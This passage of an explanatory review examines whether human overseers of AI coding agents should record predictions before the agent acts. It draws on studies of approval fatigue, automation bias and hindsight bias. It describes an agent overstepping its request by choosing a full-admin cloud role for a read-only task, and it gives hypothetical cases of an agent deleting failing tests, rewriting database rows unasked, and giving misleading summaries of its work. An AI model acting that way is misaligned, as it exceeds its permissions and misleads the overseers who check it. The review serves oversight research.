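# Asking human overseers to record predictions before an AI agent acts

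## What it means to commit to a prediction, and the problem it addresses

A prediction record is a dated note of what a person expects an AI system to do, fixed before that person sees the system act. The notes would be written by overseers, the people who check, approve or stop the work of AI agents. Agents are AI systems that carry out a task in several steps, using tools such as a command line or a browser. Overseers tend to approve what an agent shows them, and a written expectation is meant to give them something to compare the agent's work with. There are similar, older practices in other fields. Some programmers write tests before they write the code, many scientists register their hypotheses before they collect data, and pilots try to work out what the autopilot will do next. Nobody appears to have run a controlled trial of prediction records with AI agents, so the case for them rests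 mostly on these older practices and on laboratory psychology.

Suppose a subscription company charges some customers twice when they change plans mid-month. A developer asks a coding agent to fix the bug. Before the agent proposes a plan, she writes a few lines predicting what it will change, with the date and time. She expects it to change the file that calculates part-month charges and the test file next to it, in fewer than fifty lines altogether. She expects it to leave the customer database, the payment provider's settings and the code that emails invoices as they are.

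The agent then makes a change that includes both files she named, plus a script that rewrites rows in the customer database. The script might repair records that the bug had corrupted, or it might wipe out a month of payment history. She doesn't know which yet, but she knows to check the script because it wasn't in her note. The empirical question is whether she would have scrolled past it without the note.

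### Agents, permission prompts and the overseer

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who use software agents. The paper defines these agents as systems that plan and act on their own to reach a user's goals by using tools and interacting with their environment. This excludes programs that only complete lines of code as someone types. The difference matters for the overseer because a bad code suggestion does nothing until someone accepts it, whereas an agent may already have deleted a file by the time the overseer checks.

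The usual safeguard is the permission prompt, a request that a person approve a single action before the agent takes it. Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, gives a typical example. The prompt shows a short description ("Run the test suite"), the exact command, and a question about whether to proceed. The person can approve the command, approve it and stop further prompts for similar commands, hand the review to an automated check, or refuse. Many commands that only read files run without a prompt. People can also write standing rules that allow a kind of action, always require a prompt for it, or deny it, and a deny rule overrides the others. OpenAI's agent Codex has a similar "approval policy" that sets when the agent must ask, for instance before it uses the network. In both systems, the person sees the command before saying anything about what they expected it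 to be.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the same person wants the task done and has to police how the agent does it, and that a long run of permission prompts leads to "approval fatigue". Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), and paid testers in the company's experiment caught only 13.6% of the dangerous commands planted among the prompts.

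Anthropic has since made an automated check the default on its individual and team plans. The system returns to manual approval after the check blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. OpenAI still sends requests to the user by default, but lets people choose a reviewer agent instead. As a result, people see fewer individual commands. Overseers now mostly review plans, finished changes and the occasional high-stakes action, such as a change to production infrastructure, which Anthropic still recommends that people review themselves. The developer's note about a whole task suits this work better than a prediction for every command would.

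### Complacency, automation bias and rubber-stamping

Automation complacency means checking an automated system less than its reliability warrants. Someone who approves the test-suite command a hundred times without checking it is therefore not complacent if the command is harmless every time. Automation bias means following an automated suggestion despite available evidence that it is wrong. In the billing case, a complacent developer never opens the database script. A developer with automation bias opens it, sees that it deletes rows, and approves it anyway because the agent described it as a clean-up in its summary. Rubber-stamping means approving something without examining it, whether because of complacency, a deadline or something else.

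Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the empirical studies of complacency and automation bias and concluded that attention is central to both. Complacency appears when people have several things to do and their manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. A developer who starts an agent and turns to something else is in roughly this position. Complacency affects experts as well as novices, and practice alone does not eliminate it. Automation bias leads people to miss problems that the system did not flag (errors of omission) and to act on its wrong advice (errors of commission). Training and instructions do not prevent it, and it affects teams as well as individuals.

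These studies predate today's agents by more than a decade, so we can learn little about coding agents from their error rates, but the mechanism, divided attention, seems general enough to apply to them too. If it does, asking overseers to be more careful will achieve little. Recording predictions changes the procedure, which gives some reason to expect it to help more, although it also adds a manual task that requires the same attention.

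In vigilance studies, even highly motivated people could not keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happened. Bainbridge (1983) drew on these studies in *Ironies of Automation*, a theoretical paper about process plants and flight decks. The half-hour limit fits a control room better than an agent's log, where a great deal happens quickly and little of it matters.

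Two of Bainbridge's other observations apply more directly to overseeing AI agents. First, a monitor needs to know what correct behaviour would look like, which takes special training or special displays when the process is complex. Second, operators who run a plant by hand keep in mind predictions and decisions about the process rather than raw readings. Some arrived 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for what the plant was doing. An overseer who delegates a task and turns away has no such period, but having to write a prediction would make them spend at least a few minutes on similar preparation.

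Bainbridge also notes that plant managers had long tried to enforce attention by making operators keep a log, but that "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are." A developer who pastes the same lines into every prediction record would be doing much the same.

The other, more basic difficulty is that when an organisation automates a decision because human judgment is not good enough, it is unclear whose decision should stand if the human and the computer disagree. Bainbridge thought the human could judge only whether the computer's decisions were acceptable at some higher level, and called the monitor's job "an impossible task". When a strong coding agent does something the developer did not expect, the agent may simply have understood the billing code better.

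Regulators have had to decide when human approval is too superficial to count. *Meaningful human involvement*, from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), includes a case study of a recruiting tool that marks candidates red, amber or green. The manager was trained to review every score, but in practice concentrates on the green candidates and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats those rejections as solely automated, even though a person clicked the button. Its test is whether the person can really influence the decision before it takes effect, with the authority, discretion and competence to change it. Helping to design or configure the tool is not enough, because that happens before anyone decides about a particular candidate. Recruitment law doesn't govern bug fixes, but the same reasoning applies to prediction records,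 which don't make approval any more meaningful if they never change it.

### The four parts of the practice

An overseer records a prediction before seeing what the agent does, and the prediction must be specific enough to be wrong. It is then compared with what the agent did, and a rule determines what follows a mismatch, meaning any difference between the two.

Seeing the agent's plan counts as exposure. Several of the developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed treated the plan as a faithful picture of how the agent had worked, and many draft plans with the agent before it starts. A developer who reads the plan before writing down what she expects will mostly copy it, partly because of anchoring, the tendency of people's judgments to shift toward the first answer they see. Her note can then usefully show that the agent departed from its plan, but not that the plan itself would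 have surprised her. Recording the date and time of the prediction serves a related purpose, because people who know an outcome tend to believe they had expected it.

A prediction is useful if a faulty run would probably violate it and a sound run probably would not. It might cover which files will change, which systems the agent will contact, roughly how large the change will be, or whether any existing test will disappear. "The agent will fix the bug carefully" is not useful because it rules nothing out, and "the agent will edit at least one file" adds little because it will almost never be wrong.

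The comparison has to use the files and the action log, because an agent's summary of its own work may be wrong on the points that matter. Software could do part of it by checking the developer's list of files against the list of changed files. Bainbridge noted that if a computer can generate the target values shown to a process's operators, it can also do the monitoring. This point applies only partly here, because the human supplies the values. But once the developer has written her list, a program can check it more reliably than she can, so she only has to write the list and decide what a discrepancy means.

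A rule for mismatches is necessary because most of them will not point to a fault. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 tasks in 1,000 contain a serious fault, and that a mismatch occurs in 60% of the faulty tasks and 20% of the sound ones. The overseer then sees 208 mismatches, of which only 12, or about one in seventeen, come from faulty tasks. The other 8 faulty tasks are among the 792 without a mismatch. A mismatch therefore raises the chance of a fault from 2% to just under 6%, and a match lowers it to about 1%.

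Rejecting the agent's work at every mismatch would be wasteful, and approving it after every match would let 8 of the 20 faults through. A sensible rule requires the overseer to inspect the unexpected part and specifies in advance which surprises stop the work altogether, such as an unannounced write to the customer database. Without such a rule, the overseer can explain away each surprise, and probably will after a hundred or so harmless ones.

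### Predicting, requiring and answering

The developer's note is ambiguous. She wrote that the customer database "should" stay as it is, which could be a forecast, as in "the train should be here by nine", or a demand, as in "you should pay your debts". A forecast belongs in a prediction record, but a demand is a requirement, meaning a statement of what a system ought to do regardless of what anyone expects of it. She also did not write down her own answer to the problem, which might be that the fault lies in the rounding of part-months and that she would rewrite the function from scratch. In a decide-first workflow, people record such an answer before they see the AI's.

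An action can easily satisfy one of these commitments while violating another. Suppose the developer has seen this agent delete failing tests before and predicts that it will do so again. If it does, her prediction is correct, but the agent has still broken a requirement that any programmer would endorse. A procedure that reacts only to mismatches between prediction and action would let the change through.

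Suppose the agent traces the double charge to a currency library that several products share, and repairs it there. Her prediction was wrong and her own answer was worse than the agent's, but the fix meets every requirement. She may also predict correctly that the agent will patch the old function, even though she believes a rewrite would be better. And the agent's work can match her prediction, her own answer and her requirements and still be bad. If she and the agent both assume that every customer is billed in the same time zone, the fix may contain a silent defect, a fault that triggers no visible failure, and nothing she wrote down will reveal it.

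A requirement can expose an agent's overreach without any prediction, as in a real billing case that Anthropic reports. Someone at the company asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and Claude chose a cloud role with full administrative control of the account. An automated check stopped it because the role went far beyond the request. A colleague who knew Claude's habits might have predicted that exact choice, and the recorded prediction would then have matched the action.

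Most of what overseers now do in advance is set requirements for the agent. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, found that 50.5% of survey respondents reported trying to constrain what the agent can do before it starts. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues keeps a deny list of things the agent must never delete. Such a list is a good safeguard but involves no forecast, since people often forbid an action precisely because they think the agent might take it. In the "pre-commitment" that Mitchell and colleagues propose for agents, users record their own view or decision before they see the agent's recommendation, rather than a requirement or a forecast of what the agent will do.

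The evidence divides along the same lines. Laboratory studies of surprise, hindsight and how well people foresee an AI system's behaviour concern prediction itself. So do studies of pilots anticipating the autopilot, though an autopilot can do far fewer things than a coding agent. Experiments in which people decide before seeing the AI's answer test the recording of one's own answer, so a good result there does not establish that forecasting the AI would help. Tests written before code are requirements rather than predictions. Research on the order in which reviewers read a code change is about what people see first, and is only indirectly relevant to commitment. Pre-registration in science combines a prediction about the data with a promise about how the researcher will analyse them, and its main purpose is to restrain the researcher. Observations of people overseeing agents mostly record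 what happens when nobody has written down a forecast.

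## Laboratory studies of prediction: surprise, hindsight, and how well people foresee an AI system

The developer with the double-charging bug gains from her note only if writing it changes how she reacts to the agent's work and her predictions are fairly accurate. If she is often wrong about sound work, she learns little from being wrong again. Psychologists have studied the first condition, mostly by asking schoolchildren and students trivia questions. Researchers who study how people use AI have examined the second, using a video game, chatbots and yes/no questions. Few of these tasks closely resemble reviewing a coding agent's changes, though some are more similar than others.

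### What committing to an answer does

In *Explicitly predicting outcomes enhances learning of expectancy-violating information*, Brod, Greve and colleagues (2022) tested whether stating an expectation makes a difference compared with only having one. They taught 90 numerical facts, such as how many out of ten animal species are insects, to 23 schoolchildren aged 10 to 14. For half of the facts, the children marked a prediction on a ten-point scale and then saw the correct number. For the other half, they saw the number first and then marked what they would have predicted. The facts stayed on the screen equally long either way, and a memory test followed each half.

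When the children predicted first, they best remembered the numbers closest to their prediction and those furthest from it, whereas when they judged afterwards, their memory got worse as the numbers got more surprising. Predicting first therefore helped particularly with large surprises, but it did not clearly increase the total number of facts the children remembered.

The evidence is thinner than the paper's title suggests. A Covid lockdown ended the first experiment before it reached its planned 29 participants. A second experiment found the same U shape in 28 university students, but all of them predicted first, so it could not compare predicting with judging afterwards. The evidence for that comparison comes from the 23 children in the first experiment and a small supplementary study with sixth-graders and adults, whose results were in the same direction.

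The second experiment also produced a finding that may help explain why people remember large surprises. When an event violates an expectation, the brainstem releases noradrenaline and the pupils briefly widen. When students missed a number by six points or more, they were more likely to remember it if their pupils had widened more. This link did not appear for smaller misses or in the first experiment. Brod and colleagues attribute its absence from the first experiment to the smaller number of predictions per person. When they re-ran the second experiment's analysis on random halves of each student's data, the link appeared in only 260 of 1,000 attempts. That makes their explanation plausible, but it also means the effect is hard to detect without a lot of data.

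Curiosity may matter more than memory for an overseer who rubber-stamps, because her more basic problem is that she never looks at what she approves. In *Lighting the wick in the candle of learning* (Brod and Breitwieser, 2019), 29 people either predicted a number or thought of a relevant example before they saw the answer. They reported high curiosity about 56% of the facts when they had predicted and 46% when they had given an example. Their pupils also widened more after predicting, both while they waited for the answer and when it appeared.

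The difference in curiosity was barely significant on a one-sided test (p = 0.043), and predicting did not improve memory. Participants recalled 60.4% of the numbers after predicting and 59.5% after giving an example. The answer also appeared automatically after a few seconds, so participants never had to decide whether to look for it, unlike a developer, who must choose whether to open the database script or scroll past it.

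How sure people are of a prediction affects both reactions. Theobald, Galeano-Keiner and Brod (2022), in *Predicting vs. guessing*, found that students' pupils widened before the answer, a sign of curiosity, and widened most when the students were slightly more confident than usual. After the answer, their pupils widened when a confident prediction turned out to be wrong or a hesitant guess turned out to be right. These students exactly match those in the second experiment of Brod and colleagues in number, ages and sex ratio, so the two papers apparently describe the same people and shouldn't count as independent evidence.

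If the finding holds for overseers, the rule for handling a mismatch can't depend on whether the mismatch feels important. A developer who is new to a code base may write down the two files she thinks the agent is most likely to edit, without much conviction, and she will probably feel no surprise when it edits a third. She could also note how sure she is of each prediction and look first at the confident ones that failed.

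People do not always learn from being surprised. *Being proven wrong elicits learning in children* (Brod, Breitwieser and colleagues, 2020) reports an earlier study in which 51 children aged 9 to 12 were asked which of two European countries had more inhabitants. The children's pupil responses showed surprise when their predictions were wrong, but not when they made their judgements after seeing the answer. The children also ranked twelve countries by population before and after the task, and their rankings improved by about one position per country whether or not they had made predictions.

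The same children then tried to memorise the results of real German football matches. They recalled 32% of results when they had predicted them, 33% when they had judged them afterwards, and 27% when they had only compared the sizes of the clubs' logos. Thinking about the match helped, but it made no difference whether the children did so before or after they saw the result. They recalled only 21% of the results that contradicted their predictions, close to what they would have got by guessing among the five possible answers.

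Children with good inhibitory control, the ability to suppress an automatic response, tended to do better with those results. Brod and colleagues measured this ability with a game in which a child presses the button on the same side as a heart but on the opposite side from a flower. Its correlation with how well memory for unexpected results held up was 0.40. The paper's title limits the benefit of being wrong to children with better inhibitory control, which is a strong conclusion to draw from a correlation in about 50 children.

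The two studies of children are hard to reconcile. They covered similar ages, but the larger one found no advantage of predicting first for unexpected outcomes, possibly because the football task produced few very large surprises. Adults also have better inhibitory control than ten-year-olds, and in an earlier study by the same group, adults who were more surprised by a wrong prediction did correct their beliefs more. Generalizing from these children to a tired developer would be a stretch, but the results suggest that noticing a conflict and revising one's view are separate steps, and that a prediction mainly helps with noticing.

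### Hindsight bias

The 2022 experiment also shows that people who skip the prediction can overestimate how accurate it would have been. When the schoolchildren said, after seeing the answer, what they would have predicted, they were off by 1.63 points on average. The predictions they had made beforehand were off by 2.36 points, so seeing the answer made their error look nearly a third smaller.

Hindsight bias makes it worth dating a prediction record. The classic demonstration is *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (Fischhoff, 1975). Fischhoff gave people short accounts of obscure events, such as a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, with four possible outcomes for each. He told some readers that one of the four had happened. Whichever outcome he named, those readers considered it more likely than other readers did, even when he asked them to answer as if they did not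 know what had happened.

In a companion experiment from the same year, *I Knew It Would Happen*, Fischhoff and Beyth had students estimate the chances of various outcomes of President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union. After the visits, they asked the students to recall their estimates. The students tended to remember giving higher estimates than they actually had for outcomes they now believed had happened.

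Researchers have since repeated such experiments many times. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, combined 122 studies, and Guilbault and colleagues (2004), in *A meta-analysis of research on hindsight bias*, combined 95. Both found that the bias is real but on average modest. The typical overseer would therefore somewhat underestimate how unexpected the agent's action was, which matters most when the action was only slightly odd.

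The database script from the billing example is a case of this kind. Once the developer has seen the script, she can easily think of a reason for it: the bug had corrupted some records, so of course the agent had to repair them. She may then feel that she would have expected the script and see no need to check it. If her note predicts that the agent will leave the database alone, she will find it harder to feel that way.

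The students in the Nixon experiment wrote down their estimates and still misremembered them. A written estimate lets someone check the memory against the record, as Fischhoff and Beyth did. Scientists who register their hypotheses before collecting data rely on the same protection. An overseer loses most of this benefit if she compares the agent's work with her memory of the prediction instead of rereading what she wrote.

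A recorded prediction also guards against hindsight bias only on the points it covers. A developer who predicted which files the agent would change, but not how, can still convince herself afterward that she foresaw a rewritten rounding rule in one of them. She can't predict everything, so some of her judgments will always be open to hindsight bias.

### Remembering a surprise is not detecting a fault

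Remembering a surprising fact better is different from detecting a fault, and none of the trivia experiments tested detection. Each fact appeared alone on the screen with the correct number in plain view, so participants could hardly fail to see that it differed from their prediction. An overseer has to find the difference first, perhaps in a change of 400 lines, and she can't be surprised by line 310 if she never reaches it. An automatic comparison of the file lists would help by showing her the mismatch.

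A deeper difference is that the answer shown in the experiments was always true, so a child did well by giving up the prediction and accepting the surprising number. An agent's unexpected action may be right or wrong, and nobody has told the developer which, so she may have to keep her prediction and doubt the action. A procedure that made people better at accepting surprising answers could in principle also make them quicker to accept an agent's odd behaviour as standard practice.

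Surprise also takes attention from other things. Theobald and colleagues describe an experiment by Butterfield and Metcalfe (2006) in which people got worse at detecting tones just after they learned that a confident answer was wrong. Similarly, an overseer surprised by one file might read the next less carefully. This is speculative, since briefly missing tones is very different from missing a defect in code. Still, a trial of prediction records should look at faults in the parts of a change that the overseer predicted as well as in the parts that surprised her.

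These experiments support fairly narrow conclusions. Committing to an answer seems to make people more curious about the outcome and to increase their physical reaction to being wrong, and it gives them an expectation they can't revise without noticing. These effects could help an overseer who has already reached the unexpected part of the work and has time to think about it.

### How accurately people foresee an AI system

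The more accurately an overseer predicts what an agent will do when its work is sound, the fewer false alarms she has to investigate. People's accuracy depends heavily on what they are predicting and the information they have.

In *Human control redressed*, Kandul, Micheli and colleagues (2023) used a video game in which the player lands a spaceship between two flags on the moon. The 119 students in the experiment first played 30 rounds and landed safely only about one time in ten. They then watched recordings of landings by a human player and by an AI, a neural network that had learned the game by trial and error. Each recording stopped after 50% to 75% of the flight, and the students predicted whether the landing would succeed. They could earn money for correct answers but did not learn between recordings whether they had been right.

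The students correctly predicted 68% of the human landings and 59% of the AI's. The AI and the human players succeeded equally often, but they flew differently. Human players tended to steady the ship above the flags and then descend, while the AI often came down outside the flags and slid along the ground. Only half of the students knew which kind of player they were watching, and knowing made no difference. The AI therefore seems to have been harder to predict because its flying was unfamiliar, rather than because of any general attitude to machines.

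The students' 59% accuracy on the AI's landings is about what someone would have scored by answering "success" every time without watching, since 60% of the recorded landings succeeded. Kandul and colleagues compare the result with a coin toss, which it beats. Failures matter more for oversight, and students who knew they were watching the AI foresaw only 54% of its failures, compared with 66% of the human's.

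The students judged their own accuracy reasonably well. Their average estimate for the AI's landings was very close to the truth, although they did not notice that they had predicted the human's landings better. The better players were an exception. For every ten percentage points by which a student's own landing rate was higher, the student's estimate of how many predictions were correct rose by about two points, but the true number did not rise. The same may be true of code. A senior developer who knows how she would fix the billing bug may be too sure that she knows how the agent will fix it.

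The students had two advantages over an overseer. They had already watched at least half of the flight, and they only had to predict whether it would end well, not any particular manoeuvre. But the comparison may be too pessimistic in another respect, because coding agents learn from enormous amounts of human code and text. Their methods are therefore probably more familiar to a developer than sliding across the lunar surface was to these students.

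People make a different kind of error when they predict a chatbot's character. In *Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025), 80 people in the United States wrote a system prompt (the standing instructions a chatbot receives before a conversation) for a companion chatbot that offers emotional support. Before talking to it, they rated how strongly they expected it to show traits such as empathy, honesty and sycophancy (flattering users and agreeing with them too readily).

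The ratings were off for eleven of fifteen traits. People tended to err towards the chatbot they had hoped for, overestimating how empathetic, encouraging, factual and honest it would be and underestimating how sycophantic. Still, for all fifteen traits, people who predicted more of a trait generally got more of it, and for empathy the correlation was 0.68.

The study's weak point is the standard it used to judge these ratings. The researchers calculated how far a small language model's internal activity, as it read the prompt, pointed in a direction associated with each trait, rather than scoring what the chatbots said. When they checked this method on prompts written to express a trait at five different levels, the scores tracked the level well for empathy but only moderately for sycophancy. Converting people's ratings to the same scale may also have made them look more extreme than they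 were. The optimistic lean is plausible, but its size is uncertain. A developer who has just written careful instructions for an agent has the same reason to expect it to follow them.

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 19,000 examples of how people who had seen a model get one question right or wrong changed their minds about how it would do on another. These changes were consistent enough for a program to predict, but the models' actual successes and failures did not always follow the same pattern. Someone who sees a model solve a hard problem might assume that it can manage an easy one, which is less safe to assume of a model than of a person. Where mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than less capable ones on the questions that people chose to give them. GPT-4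 is now several generations old, and newer models may fail in other places, but there is no obvious reason for people to stop judging models as they would judge a colleague.

### Predicting a model's answers

In forward simulation, a person predicts what a model will output for a given input. This is the closest laboratory equivalent of a prediction record, because the participant has to say what the AI will do, whether or not the AI's output is correct.

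Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, showed 28 volunteers a yes/no question together with GPT-4's answer. The volunteers then predicted GPT-4's answer to a slightly different question, and got 61.4% right. In a second phase they also saw the model's explanation of its first answer, and got 63.4% right, or roughly fifteen more correct predictions out of 700. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

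The paper counts the two-point difference as an improvement, though with so few participants it could easily be chance. It is also far too small to justify the rise in confidence. A plausible detail in the explanation sometimes led volunteers to abandon a correct prediction for a wrong one. This is a further reason for an overseer to write her prediction before she reads the agent's plan, which may make her much more confident about what the agent will do without making her much better at predicting it.

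Accuracy varied widely around the averages, depending on how the question changed. Before seeing any explanation, volunteers were right 82% of the time when the new question only swapped a word like "all" for "some", but 36% of the time, worse than a coin toss, when it reversed an assumption behind the original. Many had predicted that the model would answer as it had before. An overseer who does the same will be right about most routine tasks but may be wrong when something important has changed.

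Explanations don't clearly help AI models in the overseer's place either. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), five models of very different strength tried to predict how another model would behave when its input changed. That model's ordinary explanations did not help them. The researchers then trained that model to explain itself better. The new explanations helped the weaker predictors but made the stronger ones less accurate, because the explanations were specific, confident and often wrong. This matters for any scheme in which a second AI writes the prediction records, but it does not show how people would respond to the same explanations.

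Studies of agents address the question less directly. The participants in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) were trying commercial agents for the first time and generally did not know what to expect when they sent a request, which the paper calls "prompt gambling". They formed their ideas of the agent from what it did next. If an overseer were this new to an agent, most mismatches between her predictions and its actions would reflect her own inexperience.

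People who already use coding agents may not have firm expectations either. *SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) describes a system that takes a recorded session between a developer and a coding agent and re-runs it with a different agent, while a language model plays the developer. Sixteen users ranked three agents, read re-runs of their own past sessions with each agent, and ranked them again. Fourteen changed their ranking, and ten of those changed their first choice. The original rankings may still have been good, since the re-runs used an imitation of the user. The users also did not predict particular steps, such as which file an agent would edit. But their beliefs about which agent would suit their work evidently changed quite easily when they saw more of what the agents did.

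### Whether feedback improves predictions

The students in the lunar lander study never found out whether their predictions were right, so they had little chance to improve. Overseers who record their predictions learn how each one turned out, and two recent experiments suggest that this feedback can help a good deal under certain conditions.

In *Learning to Trust* (2026), participants saw how confident an AI was and then immediately learned the true result. Over 50 rounds, they got better at interpreting the AI's confidence in all four versions of the task, which differed in how that confidence related to the AI's accuracy. The paper models this as learning from prediction errors, in which each error slightly shifts the next expectation.

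Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, used a procedure closer to keeping a prediction record. They asked 200 people to predict whether an AI would put a jagged curve in class A or class B. A coloured overlay marked the part of the curve that supposedly determined the AI's answer. The answer was A if that part was a peak and B if it was a valley, but participants had to work out this rule themselves. Participants learned the AI's answer after each prediction for the first 20 curves, but not for the next 20.

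Some participants had an overlay that marked exactly the right part, while for others it was shifted to cover only 85%, 70% or 55% of that part. In the 20 rounds without feedback, the group with the exact overlay predicted 69% of the AI's answers. The other three groups predicted 62%, 54% and 53%, where guessing would give 50%. In the rounds with feedback, only the group with the exact overlay rose clearly above chance, which it did by the seventh curve. Within that group, some people did very well and others did no better than guessing, and only 14 of the 51 members could describe the pattern correctly afterwards.

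The AI in this experiment was a fixed rule written by the researchers, far simpler than any language model. The curves were designed so that nobody could use outside knowledge, whereas a developer can draw on what she knows about her code base. Still, the experiment showed that feedback helped quickly when the information people predicted from was accurate, and did very little when it was somewhat misleading. A developer can probably learn from her misses if she bases her predictions on the task and the code, but twenty comparisons may teach her almost nothing if she relies on an agent's inaccurate account of how it works.

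Feedback from a prediction record is also uneven. The developer learns within minutes which files the agent changed, but she may not learn whether the change was sound until a customer complains weeks later, or may never learn it if the defect is silent. *Learning to Trust* warns that people would probably find it harder to learn from feedback that is late or missing. Her forecasts of what the agent will do should therefore improve faster than her judgment of whether it should do it, at least until a new version of the model behaves differently. As she learns an agent's bad habits, she will also come to predict them, so they will no longer appear as mismatches in the record.

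## Experiments in which people decide before seeing the AI's answer

Researchers have tested decide-first workflows much more directly than they have tested forecasts of an AI's behaviour. They had radiologists, physicians and online workers answer either before or after seeing an AI's suggestion, then compared the two groups' performance. These experiments are the closest thing to a trial of prediction records, although participants gave their own answer to a problem and did not predict what the AI would do.

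### When the AI's answer comes first

The case for deciding first rests on anchoring. In 1974 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed that people's estimates move towards a number they have just seen, even when it has nothing to do with the question. An AI's suggestion is relevant and usually right, so moving towards it is often sensible. But people also move towards wrong suggestions, and once they have seen one they can't find out what they would have thought without it.

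Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), asked 27 radiologists to grade mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a grade that the radiologists believed an AI had suggested. The researchers had simulated the AI, and 12 of the 40 suggestions in the main part of the experiment were wrong. According to Sánchez's review of AI in clinical reasoning, *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), inexperienced radiologists graded 79.7% of images correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3% and 24.8% for moderately experienced radiologists, and 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced ones.

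Because every image came with an AI suggestion, nobody knows how well these radiologists would have graded the 12 images unaided. Some of the images may have been hard, though that seems unlikely to explain a drop of sixty points. A hospital would also be unlikely to keep an AI that was wrong 30% of the time. No group graded the images before seeing the AI's suggestions, so the experiment shows how large the problem can be but doesn't test whether answering first reduces it. In a press release from RSNA (2023), the North American radiology society, Dratsch said the team wanted to explore ways of presenting AI output that encourage radiologists to engage with it critically.

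Mammogram readers seem to look less carefully where an AI has found nothing. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a trade report on a study published in July 2026, the median reader's sensitivity (the share of cancers caught) fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly indicated no cancer. Readers also looked at those images less often and for less time. A developer may likewise look less carefully at a file that an agent's summary describes as routine.

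*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) included the unaided comparison that the mammography experiment lacked. Nine radiologists read the same 20 brain scans with and without an AI, at least four weeks apart. When they used the AI, they had to look at its marks before the scan itself. On half of the scans, the AI's marks included one where there was no aneurysm (a bulge in an artery). The three inexperienced readers confidently dismissed these places in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 with the false mark. The three most experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 either way.

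The same AI raised the inexperienced readers' detection of real aneurysms from 69% to 100%, so they would have missed more aneurysms without its marks. Two radiologists also said they would feel obliged to follow up a mark they did not believe, because of the legal risk of ignoring it. Deciding first would not reduce that pressure, and an overseer who has to justify overruling an agent may well feel it too.

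Seeing an AI's answer can also make people less willing to admit that they don't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people were asked hard questions about visual details in films. The researchers chose questions that the AI would nearly always get wrong. In the last experiment, where the AI's answer appeared automatically, people declined to answer 1% of the questions, compared with 35% among people who had no AI. In an earlier experiment, access to the AI cut correct answers from 28% to 10%, while average confidence more than doubled.

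The loss of accuracy follows from the choice of questions, but the disappearance of "I don't know" answers is a real finding, and paying people for correct answers brought back only a few of them. An overseer's most useful conclusion is often "I don't know why the agent touched this table", and she is more likely to reach it if she hasn't already read a fluent explanation.

### Making people think before they accept

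Cognitive forcing means adding a step at the moment of decision that interrupts a quick judgment and makes the person think. Hospitals use checklists and diagnostic pauses for this purpose, or ask a doctor to rule out a particular alternative. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied the idea to AI advice in an experiment with 199 online workers. The workers looked at photographs of meals, identified the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and chose a lower-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI made suggestions and got the ingredient wrong in a quarter of the meals.

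The experiment had six arms. In one, workers had no AI. In two others, they immediately saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation, and one of these arms also showed the AI's confidence when it was unsure. The remaining three used cognitive forcing: workers had to click a button to see the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or give their own answer first and then decide whether to change it.

When the AI was wrong, workers who immediately saw its suggestion accepted its choice of ingredient 64% of the time, compared with 48% in the forcing arms. They found the right ingredient in 8% of these meals, compared with 27% for workers in the forcing arms and 49% for workers without any AI. Forcing therefore recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the wrong advice. On the complete answer, which included the replacement, workers followed the wrong advice 30% of the time without forcing and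 26% with it, a difference that could easily be chance.

Across all the meals, forcing made almost no difference, with 57% of ingredients right compared with 56%. Since the forcing arms did much better when the AI was wrong, they must have done somewhat worse when it was right. Calculated from the averages, that loss was about five percentage points, but the AI was right on three times as many meals as it was wrong.

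There is little evidence about the decide-first arm in particular. Buçinca and colleagues report only pooled results for the three forcing arms, and add that the arms did not differ significantly from one another. Each arm had fewer than 50 people on average, and each person saw only three wrong suggestions in that arm, so only a large difference between arms would have been statistically significant. So deciding first may still have produced most of the benefit or hardly any of it.

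Buçinca and colleagues also split the workers by "need for cognition", a measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking, and concluded that forcing mainly helped those who enjoy it. That seems right for the complete answer. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised correct answers from 2% to 11% among workers high in need for cognition, and from 3% to 6% among the others. But the two groups gained by similar amounts on the ingredient alone, from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26%. Whether forcing helps less motivated people less therefore depends a good deal on the measure used.

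Workers found the forcing designs more complex. Those high in need for cognition liked and trusted them less, even though they benefited at least as much as the others. More generally, the designs people liked and trusted least were the ones that helped them most when the AI's advice was wrong. If a team lets its developers turn off such a step, many of them probably will.

Earlier experiments had isolated the effect of deciding first, with less encouraging results. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) describes two of them, in which lay participants made predictions with an algorithm's help. Green and Chen (2019) found marginal gains when people had to record a provisional prediction before seeing the algorithm's. Fogliato and two other colleagues (2021) used a similar set-up and detected neither anchoring nor any difference in performance.

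### The veterinary radiologists

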